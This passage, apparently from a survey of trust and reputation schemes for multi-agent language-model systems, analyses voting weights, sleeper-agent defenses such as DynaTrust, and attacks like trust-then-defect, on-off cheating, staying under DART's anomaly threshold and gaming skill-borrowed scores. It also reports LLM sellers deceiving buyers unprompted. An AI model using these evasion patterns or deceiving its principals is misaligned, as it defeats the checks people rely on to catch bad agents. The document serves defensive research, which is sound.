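Multiplying votes by the score without this conversion barely helps. In the group of one strong agent and four weak ones, the strong agent's vote would count as 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 weak votes, so every decision would be the same as with equal votes.

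A long record can also go stale, for instance when an operator replaces the model behind an agent. Many systems therefore multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, before adding each new result. Suppose an agent gives 100 right answers and then only wrong ones. Its score falls to 0.5 after seven wrong answers with a factor of 0.9, compared with 100 without forgetting. However, forgetting makes the score less precise, because with this factor the counts never add up to more than ten results.

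The Beta score treats every rating as honest, which is risky when raters may lie. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, weights each rating by the rater's own trust. Every member divides one unit of trust among the members that have served it well. A member's overall score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's overall score. Because each score depends on the others, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. At each step it also returns a little trust to a few members chosen in advance as trustworthy. Two liars who praise only each other therefore end up with no trust, as long as no trusted member vouches for either. Fake raters are harder to stop once one of them has earned some real trust.

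### Halving the weight of every agent that was wrong

Unlike either of these scores, the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1989, comes with a guarantee about how often the group will be right. Each of n agents starts with a weight of 1, and the group picks the answer with the most total weight. Once the right answer is known, the algorithm halves the weight of every agent that was wrong.

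Whenever the group errs, agents holding at least half of the total weight were wrong. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M group mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best agent has made m mistakes and still holds a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

If the best of ten agents makes five mistakes, the group makes at most about 20, no matter how many questions it answers.

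The argument assumes nothing about the other nine agents, which may collude or change their behavior at any time. Suppose all nine always back the same wrong answer and the tenth is always right. The combined weight of the nine halves after each question, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and 0.56, while the tenth agent's weight stays at 1. The group is therefore wrong on the first four questions and right from the fifth on. This doesn't contradict the requirement that n ≥ 3f+1, because here an outside source gives the group the correct answer after every question.

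The bound is less impressive when even the best agent errs often. If the best agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the group may make up to 249, which is worse than following that agent alone. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), which applies the algorithm to models that write database queries, also describes a randomized version that picks one agent with probability proportional to its weight. If this version halves weights in the same way, its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, or about 143 in this case, provided an attacker can't predict the draw.

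A more serious weakness is that the guarantee limits the number of mistakes, regardless of how much damage each one does. An agent that handles twenty small payments correctly and then misdirects a very large one loses half its weight, just as it would for misdirecting a small one. Later versions of the algorithm base the penalty on the size of the loss, but they still apply it only after the money is gone.

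### Sharing credit and blame in a team

When a team produces one joint answer, somebody has to work out which agents deserve the credit. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score that starts at a default such as 0.5 and changes after every question:

1. The agents answer, usually after exchanging messages. A coordinator, which is another language model that the system trusts, combines their answers with the credibility scores in view.
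2. A judge model gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1.
3. The system estimates each agent's contribution to that answer.
4. It multiplies each agent's score by 1 + η × contribution × reward, where η sets how fast scores change.

Suppose η = 0.5 and an agent with a score of 0.5 has a contribution of 0.4. The agent's score rises to 0.6 if the team's answer earns a reward of 1 and falls to 0.4 if it earns −1. An agent that contributed nothing keeps its score either way, so an honest agent whose advice the team ignored isn't penalized for the team's mistake.

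When agents don't talk to each other, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in reward from adding the agent's answer, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. For five agents, the calculation needs a reward for each of the 32 possible subsets. If the agents do talk, each subset would also need its own discussion, so the judge instead estimates contributions from the messages.

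When contributions can be negative, the printed formulas can raise the scores of agents that lie. Suppose two liars outvote one honest agent, giving a reward of −1. The liars' answers lowered the team's reward, so their Shapley values are negative (−5/6 each, if a tie earns zero), while the honest agent's is 2/3. The formulas multiply each agent's value by the reward, so the liars' scores rise and the honest agent's falls. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that adversaries' scores fell in their experiments, so their program may treat the signs differently.

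Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of five with three adversaries, using small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. On grade-school math, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 team from 23% to 43% and that of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%, compared with the same coordinator without scores. A plain majority vote did even better on these problems, although most of the voters were hostile. They explain that the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, so the opposition was fairly mild.

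On math and statistics exam questions, accuracy stayed close to 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were hostile, while the simpler methods never got above 24%. That stability is less reassuring because the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

The team could survive a hostile majority because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was outside the team and stronger than any member. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.2, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on grade-school math fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini wasn't good enough to grade code. On 50 programming problems, a single Llama 3.2 agent solved 32%, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge would raise the question of why it shouldn't just do the task itself.

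### Writing trust weights into the prompt

A coordinator can weight answers after a debate, but by then the honest agents may already have changed their minds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies trust weights during the debate instead. It starts from a model of opinion change in human groups, in which each agent's belief is a mix of its first answer and its peers' current beliefs. The model fitted the belief changes of six language models well, with R² values between 0.85 and 0.98.

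Let ψ be the share of an honest agent's settled belief that comes from its peers, and w the part of its attention to peers that goes to an attacker who never budges. If every agent hears every other, the attacker's share of the honest agents' final beliefs is

ψw / (1 − ψ(1−w))

With ψ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the formula gives the attacker a share of 44%. This is higher than the product ψw, which is 16%, because the honest agents also pick up the attacker's view from each other. Lowering w to 0.05 cuts the share to 17%. In this model, the weight makes no difference to an agent that hears only the attacker.

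In the experiments, the owner of the system sets the weights by checking each agent's first answer, before any discussion, on questions with known answers. The owner then attaches the weight to each message. The other agents read, say, "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650" next to a peer's argument, and their prompt tells them to rank their peers by trust and follow the high-trust consensus instead of a simple majority. An agent can't see or change its own weight. Abedini and colleagues compare two ways of setting it:

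- **Warm-up.** Every agent answers ten test questions first. Its weight is its accuracy squared, so 80% right gives 0.64, and the weight then stays fixed.
- **Sparse updates.** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the weights after each check.

The table shows how often an attacker talked honest agents out of right answers, counting only questions that all of them got right when no attacker was present. The attacker was a single agent defending a wrong answer it had received in advance.

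| Honest agents' model | No trust weights | Sparse updates | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

Abedini and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent across models, but sparse updates made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly easier to mislead. The reductions for the other models are large. This is also one of the few defenses with good evidence on whether honest agents keep their correct answers.

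The attack was easy to detect, though. An agent that is always wrong scores zero on ten warm-up questions and gets a weight of zero. Ten questions are much worse at ranking honest agents. An agent that is right 90% of the time outscores one that is right 80% of the time in only 62% of such tests, ties in 21% and scores lower in the rest. Fixed weights also give no protection against an attacker that behaves well during the warm-up.

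In the group with one strong agent and four weak ones, squaring each agent's accuracy makes the strong agent's vote worth 2.25 weak votes instead of 1.5. All four weak agents must then agree to overrule it, and the group's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 89%.

### A different record for each kind of question

A single score can't show that an agent may be good at economics and poor at engineering. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, give each agent a memory of past debates, including who said what and who was right. For a new question, the agent retrieves similar debates and scores each peer by how often it was right in them, giving more weight to debates where the peer's answer resembles its current one. Suppose three past debates have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and last. Its score is (0.9 + 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.70. The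 agent marks peers above 0.55 as "high confidence" and peers below 0.45 as "low confidence", and leaves the rest unmarked.

The gains over ordinary debate were modest. Average accuracy across four question sets rose from 57.1% to 60.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.1% to 78.0% with Qwen3-8B, and from 48.4% to 50.5% with Gemma-3-4B. Part of the gain came from showing agents the old debates, not from the trust marks.

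The marks mattered more when most agents started out wrong. In those debates, Jin and colleagues counted how often an agent with the right answer switched to a wrong one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the marks lowered this rate from 41% to 25.5% on engineering questions. They also lowered it on math and general-knowledge questions, but it rose slightly on economics questions, from 14.8% to 15.7%.

### Can agents work out whom to trust?

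In these systems a program keeps the trust scores, but an agent could also read the history and decide for itself whom to trust. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) suggests this is possible in principle. It shows how to construct a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that runs the weighted majority algorithm internally. But that construction also needs the right answer after each round, which a history of group discussions usually doesn't contain.

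Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models can identify a reliable peer without being told which past answers were right. Each model read four peers' answers to five earlier questions, and had to grade the answers itself and name the most reliable peer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer in 85% to 92.5% of cases. Two small Qwen3 models did so in 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

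These figures rest on 40 test questions, and the peers were unusually easy to tell apart. One was always right, because Zhou, Song and colleagues had given it the correct answers, and the other three made deliberate errors. A model that is sure of the answer to just one of the five old questions can identify the reliable peer. Ranking four honest peers with accuracies between 60% and 90% from five questions would be nearly impossible, even with an answer key.

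Small models that saw their peers' track records and current answers together mostly ignored the track records, even after training. Zhou, Song and colleagues therefore split the task. The model first reads only the track records and summarizes how reliable each peer is, then sees the new question with that summary. On a broad set of exam questions, where peers gave answers without reasoning, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 84.4% to 96.7%. To check that the model was using the summary, they made the reliable peer wrong and an unreliable one right on the final question, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini lost only about four points in the same test, apparently because it relied more on its own judgment.

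Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied a negotiation with no right answer to check. Five agents negotiated a deal over five issues, and four of them had to accept it. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same agents played 20 games in a row, and each carried over only its trust scores for the others. Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

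Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of computing the scores, including a version of Beta reputation. In the Beta version, after each game, an agent counts the cooperative and uncooperative acts it saw from each party, and a program turns the counts into a score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the main setting, this method gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. But the saboteur's score stayed near the neutral 0.5 while honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, because agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others.

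When agents received these accurate scores with no advice on using them, none of the conditions significantly raised the share of games that ended in a deal. Honest parties still turned down acceptable offers from partners they trusted, hoping for better ones. Some also reasoned that the saboteur would reject the deal anyway, so their own vote didn't matter.

Explicit advice made a large difference for one model, Grok-4.1-Fast. In the setting with more flexible parties, its groups reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 68.5% with Beta scores and advice. Sarker and colleagues found that the advice lowered the deal rate in most cases when every score was fixed at 0.5, and that random scores gave no significant improvement. But adding only the advice to scores that agents had formed without it raised the rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the same setting, so the agents already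 had the useful information. The advice made no significant difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which formed the most accurate scores.

These figures measure liveness. Two other models in the study already reached a deal in about 95% of games without any trust scores, which left them little room to improve.

### Who supplies the right answer?

These methods can count a result only after it has been judged good or bad. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known soon enough to settle this. A group that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity learns the answer a day later, so weighted majority suits it well. In many other tasks, anyone who could check every answer would have little need for the group.

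Checking some answers can be enough. If a program checks a random fifth of the questions, the weighted majority bound applies only to those questions. They are a fair sample, so the expected number of mistakes across all questions is at most 2.41(m + 5 log₂ n), where n is the number of agents and m is the number of mistakes the best agent makes. For ten agents and a best agent with five mistakes, that is about 52, compared with 20 when every answer is checked. The agents must not be able to predict which questions will be checked, so Abedini and colleagues pick them at random.

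Ranking honest agents takes many more checks than catching a crude saboteur. Reliably telling an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes roughly 200 checked answers from each, or 1,000 questions if one answer in five is checked.

Signals that are easier to get than the correct answer have weaknesses. The system in *LLM-Based SQL Generation* adjusts its weights according to whether a database query was correct if it has an answer key, and otherwise according to whether the query ran, but a query that adds up the wrong year's sales can still run. Jin and colleagues took their outcomes from benchmark labels. They suggest a verifier model could replace the labels, but warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

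A judge model makes errors, and how much they matter depends on which errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With enough questions, the Beta scores settle at these values:

| Agent | With an answer key | With the judge | With the judge, if the liar can fool it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
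| Liar, always wrong | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Random errors by the judge bring the trust scores closer together but keep them in the right order. A dishonest agent that has learned what the judge prefers ends up with the highest score, and asking more questions only strengthens this mistaken result.

Grading agents against the group's own majority is the easiest substitute for checking against known answers, and the most dangerous. If three of five agents always back the same wrong answer, this method gives each of the three a score of 11/12 after ten questions. The two honest agents get 1/12, even if they were right every time. Log-odds weights would then count each honest vote as evidence against the answer it supports.

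With an honest majority, the damage is smaller, and an expert loses only some credit, as it does when Ai and colleagues build an answer key from the agents' own votes.

Grading agents against the trust-weighted vote creates a feedback loop. An agent with more than half of the weight decides every vote, so its record never shows a mistake.

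## What happens when an agent earns trust and then defects?

An agent's record describes only its past behavior, even if every answer in it was verified, and an attacker who knows that the group relies on records can build a good one on purpose. In a trust-then-defect attack, an agent behaves well until it has a high trust weight, then uses that weight to do harm.

A trusted agent can defect in several ways. It may betray the group once, when the stakes are highest, and never return. It may alternate between honest and dishonest spells so that each honest spell repairs the damage to its reputation from the last dishonest one, which is known as an on-off attack. It may be honest on small tasks and cheat on a large one, or earn trust in one skill and exploit it in another. The same pattern can appear without being planned from the start, as when an attacker hijacks a reliable agent or its owner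 quietly swaps in a worse model.

### What forty honest rounds buy

Suppose an agent answers honestly for 40 rounds and then gives only wrong answers. Its Beta score, (1 + good)/(2 + good + bad), is 41/42, or about 0.98, when it starts to defect, and falls to 41/82, or 0.5, after 40 wrong answers. A group that trusts any agent with a score of at least 0.5 will trust this one for its first 41 wrong answers.

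If old results lose 10% of their weight each round, seven defections are enough to bring the agent's trust below one half. But bad results fade as quickly as good ones, so after 100 defections in a row, the agent needs only seven honest rounds to get back above one half. If nothing faded, it would need 60 to reach one half.

The usual remedy is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. The simplest way is to count each bad result several times (ten times in the last row of the table).

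| Rule | Score after 1 defection | Score after 5 | Defections needed to fall below one half | Honest rounds needed to recover to one half after 100 defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta score | 0.95 | 0.87 | 41 | 60 |
| Old results fade by 10% a round | 0.83 | 0.57 | 7 | 7 |
| Each bad result counts ten times | 0.79 | 0.45 | 5 | 960 |

With both remedies in place, a single defection is enough to take the score below one half, but two honest rounds bring it back.

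Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a fixed rate of forgetting is ineffective because agents change their behavior at different speeds and times. They also describe an energy-trading scheme in which an agent that cheats regains trust after cooperating three times in a row. An attacker who knows this rule can plan when to cheat again.

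### Who else pays the penalty

Counting each bad result ten times slows on-off attacks but doesn't prevent them. To keep its score at one half, an agent must give ten honest answers for every dishonest one, so it can cheat at most once in eleven rounds, compared with every other round under the plain Beta score.

Honest agents also make mistakes. Under the tenfold penalty, one that is right 90% of the time ends up with a score of about 0.47, and one that is right 80% of the time with 0.29. A penalty heavy enough to deter a cheat may therefore exclude half the group. An honest agent that errs once in eleven answers also gets the same score as a fraud that cheats once in eleven, though the fraud can choose which answer to spoil.

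Heavy penalties suit actions that honest agents rarely take, such as telling a colleague to install malicious code. They are less suitable for wrong answers to hard math problems, which are not rare among honest agents.

### DynaTrust and the sleeper agents

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply a penalty of this kind to dangerous instructions. Their target is the sleeper agent, which works normally until a trigger sets off its malicious behavior. The defense has four steps:

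1. A small, fast model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another and lets the clearly harmless ones through.
2. A jury examines the rest. The system picks jurors whose roles fit the subject and whose own trust scores are high, and weights each juror's vote by its trust score times its stated confidence.
3. The verdict blocks or passes the instruction and updates the sender's Beta counts. A safe instruction adds ω to the good count, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to the bad count. Ψ is a penalty factor much larger than 1, and ω is larger for critical tasks.
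4. If the sender's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a clean copy in the same role.

The factor ω partly protects against an agent that is honest on minor tasks and cheats on critical ones, because the agent loses more trust for cheating on a critical task. But ω also multiplies the trust gained from good results, so critical tasks are the quickest way to earn trust.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four agent frameworks and five underlying models. They mixed ordinary programming problems with prompts meant to trigger an attack, at a ratio of five to one.

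| Defense | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable | 85.4% |
| Cut off an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

AgentShield, an earlier defense that judges each interaction without any history, blocked 48.7% of attacks. Removing agents at the first failed check blocks slightly more attacks than DynaTrust does, but it reduces the team's useful work by nearly a fifth, while DynaTrust barely reduces it.

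Li and colleagues also ran the system with trust updates switched off. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, it then blocked about 80% of attacks and flagged about 7% of harmless tasks. Trust history therefore raises the share of attacks blocked by about twelve percentage points and cuts false alarms by about two thirds.

The attacks followed patterns from AdvBench, a standard collection of openly harmful requests, so a juror could often recognize one without knowing anything about the sender. A sleeper that slipped a subtle bug into otherwise good code would be a harder test.

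One 100-turn run shows how tolerance can delay the removal of a malicious agent. A sleeper agent mixed attacks with normal work, and its score dropped sharply at attacks such as those on turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered. The system removed it on turn 69, when its score reached 0.226, 62 turns after the drop on turn 7. The jury could still block individual instructions in the meantime. Li and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a single malicious action can make trust collapse, but that did not happen in this run.

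An attacker can also target the jury. Agents with high trust scores become jurors, so a patient attacker can earn a say in judging others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs most of the chosen experts to be honest, and that a hostile group could dominate one subject area and vouch for its own members.

### Cheating in a steady rhythm

A system can consider only an agent's most recent results instead of gradually reducing the weight of older ones. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) does this for agents that receive tasks from a central scheduler. After each task, it computes an anomaly score between 0 and 1 from whether the task failed, how good the output was, whether the output passed verification, how well the task suited the agent, and how late it was. If an agent's average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, the system permanently excludes it.

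Kumal and colleagues simulated 19 honest agents and three that turned hostile at round 30 of 150:

| Share of outputs the attacker corrupted | Rounds until exclusion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 60% | 20 |

The system excluded no honest agent. The task success rate fell from 100% to 87.6% in rounds 30 to 64 and was 99.8% afterwards.

The table suggests that an attacker takes longer to catch if it cheats less, and the way the window averages scores suggests that it could avoid detection indefinitely. Suppose an attacker corrupts exactly three tasks in every five, always in the same pattern. Even if each corrupted task got the maximum anomaly score of 1, the attacker's average would be about 0.61, because its honest work scores close to zero, so it would never reach the 0.65 threshold. The attacker that corrupted 60% of its outputs was caught only because its cheating was irregular.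 If it cheated at random, about a third of all runs of five tasks would contain four or more corrupted ones.

A lower threshold catches such an attacker but also excludes some honest agents. In a separate simulation, a threshold of 0.35 cut the average delay to 7.3 rounds but wrongly excluded 13.2% of honest agents. Thresholds of 0.55 and above excluded no honest agents, but delays reached 15.7 rounds. Lengthening the window from 3 tasks to 20 raised the delay from 6.1 rounds to 48. Kumal and colleagues say they did not test attackers who know the threshold and stay below it.

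DART also lowers an agent's reputation when it misbehaves, and the scheduler considers reputation when it assigns tasks, but this seems to matter much less than exclusion. The scheduler converts each agent's score into a probability with a formula that favors high scorers only mildly. The worst attacker's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.057. If the scheduler gives equal weight to skill, reputation and workload, that drop makes the attacker only about 13% less likely to be picked. In the first 50 rounds, the three attackers received 12.4% of all tasks, close to the 13.6% that three agents out of 22 would get if tasks were assigned at random.

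That attacker's trust score was 0.50 when it turned hostile, the same neutral value every agent started with. It had 30 rounds to build trust but made no net gain in its score, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers with a strong reputation.

### The first betrayal

All of these rules respond to a betrayal only after it has happened, and no rule based on the record alone can do better. If two agents have each given 40 right answers, and one will lie on question 41 while the other stays honest, their records are identical up to that point. Any formula that computes trust from the record must therefore give them the same weight. Similarly, in the Byzantine generals problem, Lieutenant 1 could receive the same messages whether the commander was loyal or a traitor.

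Agents that earn trust by answering correctly can later outvote an honest majority. Suppose seven honest agents have each answered 32 of 40 questions correctly, and three capable attackers have each answered all 40 correctly. With log-odds weights from the Beta score, each honest vote weighs ln(33/9) = 1.30 and each attacker's weighs ln 41 = 3.71. On question 41, the three attackers agree on a wrong answer. Their combined weight is 11.1, against 9.1 for the honest agents, so the wrong answer wins even though seven of the ten agents rejected it.

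The attackers make the group get one question of their choice wrong, but the attack fails on question 42 if the seven honest agents agree again. The attackers' one mistake lowers each of their weights to ln(41/2) = 3.02, so the honest agents win by 9.3 to 9.1.

Weights that vary less would have prevented this. If the group had multiplied votes by the Beta score itself, the attackers would have had a total weight of 2.9 against 5.5. This is another argument for capping weights.

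### Checking the answer as well as the record

The other way to limit a first betrayal is to look at what the agent has just submitted. *MiniRep* presents a system that does this before it counts the votes. It gives each new answer a quality score between 0 and 1, based partly on how well the answer agrees with the others and partly on the opinion of a small language model trained to judge correctness. A second, much smaller model estimates the risk that the answer is an attack. The system then multiplies the agent's weight from its record by

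exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

An answer that shows no sign of risk but scores 0.3 below the median for quality keeps 41% of its weight. In the example above, that would cut the three attackers' weight from 11.1 to 4.5, and the honest agents would win question 41. If the system judges an answer to be an attack and blocks it, the answer keeps less than 0.001% of its weight.

The record follows the rule of slow gain and quick loss. When an answer is worse than the agent's recent average, the average moves 30% of the way toward it, and when the answer is better, only 8%. An agent with an average of 0.9 that gives one answer of quality 0.2 drops to 0.69, and needs 18 answers of quality 0.9 to get back above 0.85. A blocked answer also costs the agent nearly all its influence for at least the next three tasks. (A separate rule limits the combined weight of agents that run on the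 same model.)

The experiments used groups of ten agents, three of them hostile, with 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average accuracy over 112 combinations of group and attack was 61.95% for MiniRep and 54.37% for the best alternative, which was plain Beta reputation. The scores without any attack change how that gap looks:

| Method, on MATH | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
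|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25% | 43.75% | 15.50 points |
| Beta reputation | 55.25% | 54.37% | 0.88 points |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 4.80 points |

MiniRep led Beta reputation by 11.5 points without attacks and by 7.6 points under attack, so it lost more points to the attackers than Beta reputation did. It is still a better way of combining answers to math problems, probably because it examines each answer. Its advantage also depended on having good agents to choose from, since groups made up only of the weaker models scored 35.7% with MiniRep and 36.0% with Beta reputation.

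Two of the seven attacks involve building trust first. In the "on-off" attack, the hostile agents behave well for 30 tasks and then attack on all of the remaining 70. In the "adaptive" attack, only some of the hostile agents attack on a given task, and the attacker chooses them based on the current state of the defense. For programming tasks, the paper reports results for each of these two attacks with four choices of which agents are hostile. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of these eight cases, tied in two and lost in one.

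The system won by one to three points, or one to three programs out of 100, and its one loss was also by three points. In one case it scored 83% under attack and 79% without an attack. The attackers weren't trying to raise its score, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The alternatives also did well here, scoring 78% to 82%. EigenTrust and Beta reputation both held up because these attackers never stop once they start, so an agent's track record is enough to handle them after a few tasks.

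Majority voting fell from 83% to between 45% and 48% under the on-off attack, although only three in ten agents were hostile. The likely reason is that the voting rule for code matches programs by structure. Honest agents rarely write identical programs, so three attackers who submit the same wrong one can form the largest bloc.

The small model that looks for attacks contributed less than one might expect, given that its training examples included both trust-building attacks. On programming tasks, the combined detector flagged only about 9% of hostile answers from the five kinds of attack it had seen. On MATH it flagged about 35%. The model that judges correctness did better on MATH, giving a low rating to 98% of the hostile answers, but it also gave a low rating to 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong.

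All methods received the same stored answers, with no debate between agents. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the hostile agents could only vote and couldn't persuade the others. The results therefore don't show what happens when a trusted agent uses its reputation to talk the others out of a right answer. Checking the submitted answers at the end would be a weaker protection in that case, because some of the honest agents' answers would also be wrong, and agreement with the others is part of the quality score.

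### A record earned in the wrong skill

Giving each agent a separate score for each skill seems a natural way to stop it from using a good record on one skill to gain trust on another. It also makes better use of honest agents. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examined published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as phone, notes and payments. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, and sending each task to the best agent for its app gave 0.784.

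An agent may have done very few tasks of a given kind, so its score can also draw on evidence from related skills, at a reduced weight. In Xia and Wang's formula, an agent's score for phone tasks is a weighted average of its results, with weight 1 for each phone result and weight β (for example, 0.1) for each result from a related skill.

This fails badly for an agent with no phone results at all. Suppose it has completed one note-taking task perfectly. Its phone score is

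(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

The small weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so one borrowed success gives a perfect score. An honest agent with a long and nearly perfect phone record then ranks second. When Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the AppWorld agents, the system sent it the phone tasks. The loss in competence compared with the best choice rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

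Limiting how many note-taking results an agent can collect doesn't help, because one is enough. Reducing β doesn't help in principle either, because it cancels out. Xia and Wang also tried borrowing only between skills in which the same agents tend to do well. This worked in their simulations of honest agents but failed here, because honest agents that do well with notes also tend to do well with phone tasks (the correlation is 0.86).

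A rule against borrowing any evidence for an agent that has never tried the target skill reduced the attacker's gain to zero. The attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing. That failure counts fully, so the attacker needs many note-taking successes to outweigh it. With 64, its score is 6.4/7.4 = 0.86, and it captures the phone tasks again. Xia and Wang consider this a lot to require of an attacker, but 64 successes may not be much for a program that can complete easy note-taking jobs all day.

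The starting counts in the Beta formula would also help, although Xia and Wang don't test them. One borrowed success with a weight of 0.1 would then give a score of 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 instead of 1. To overtake an honest agent with a score of 0.9, the attacker would need more than 80 borrowed successes.

The attacker so far has been bad at phone tasks. Xia and Wang also tried one that mixed in some genuine attempts at the target skill, but it failed because its real failures lowered its score. An attacker that is good at phone tasks doesn't need trust earned on other skills. It can earn a good phone record honestly and then cheat on an important phone call, and separate scores for each skill don't prevent this.

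### When there is no future left to lose

A trust record deters cheating because a cheat loses future work, so it deters less when that work is worth less. Suppose an agent's owner earns $1 from each honest task and expects 40 more tasks. If cheating once would lose all of them, a theft pays only if it brings in more than $40. In the last round, the owner has no future work to lose, so any theft pays.

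A group can therefore discourage defection by keeping the value of each task below what the agent would lose by defecting. An agent that has completed 40 $1 jobs and has 40 more ahead shouldn't handle a $10,000 payment unsupervised, however good its score.

Human sellers seem to respond to these incentives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o plays both the buyers and the sellers. Each round, a seller decides what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's counts of good and bad ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

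Lying is profitable here because price depends on the advertised quality and cost on the real one. Suppose a high-quality product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a low-quality one costs $2. An honest seller of the high-quality product earns $4, and one that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $8. The only punishment is a bad rating, which becomes visible some number of rounds later. A rating that appears after the market closes has no effect, so if the delay is two rounds, a seller can cheat in the last two rounds without being punished.

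Lei and colleagues found that agents acting as sellers misrepresented quality of their own accord when ratings were the only check on them. The same happened in an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers.

The alternative tested was a warrant, which is money the seller stakes on its claim. A buyer who receives something worse than advertised can pay a small fee to challenge the sale and then collects the stake. In the example, a seller that lies about a warranted product earns 10 − 2 − E, where E is the stake. This is less than the $4 it would earn by being honest if E is more than $4. If buyers challenge only half of the bad sales, the stake has to exceed $8. Because the penalty applies to each sale, it works as well in the last round as in the first and needs no record of past sales.

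In the simulation, warrants reduced deception and left buyers and sellers better off overall. They also held up better when Lei and colleagues put sellers under financial pressure through messages in their chat channel. The results come from one older model in a market with only two levels of quality.

The stake has to grow with the gain from defecting, so protecting a very large transaction means locking up a very large sum. Staking also requires an owner with money to lose and an outcome that somebody can check afterwards. A buyer can see that a product is poor, but if agents vote on a question whose answer nobody ever checks, nothing would trigger the loss of the stake.

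## What if several votes come from the same source?

Quorums, trust records and most voting rules treat each agent as a separate source of evidence. This assumption fails when honest agents run on the same or similar models and make the same mistakes, or when one attacker controls several agents that look unrelated.

### How many votes are ten agents worth?

Suppose n agents are equally accurate and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The effective number of voters is

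n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The average of n agents with correlated errors is as reliable as the average of m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of the n correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys that interview clusters of similar people.

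Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Agents | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

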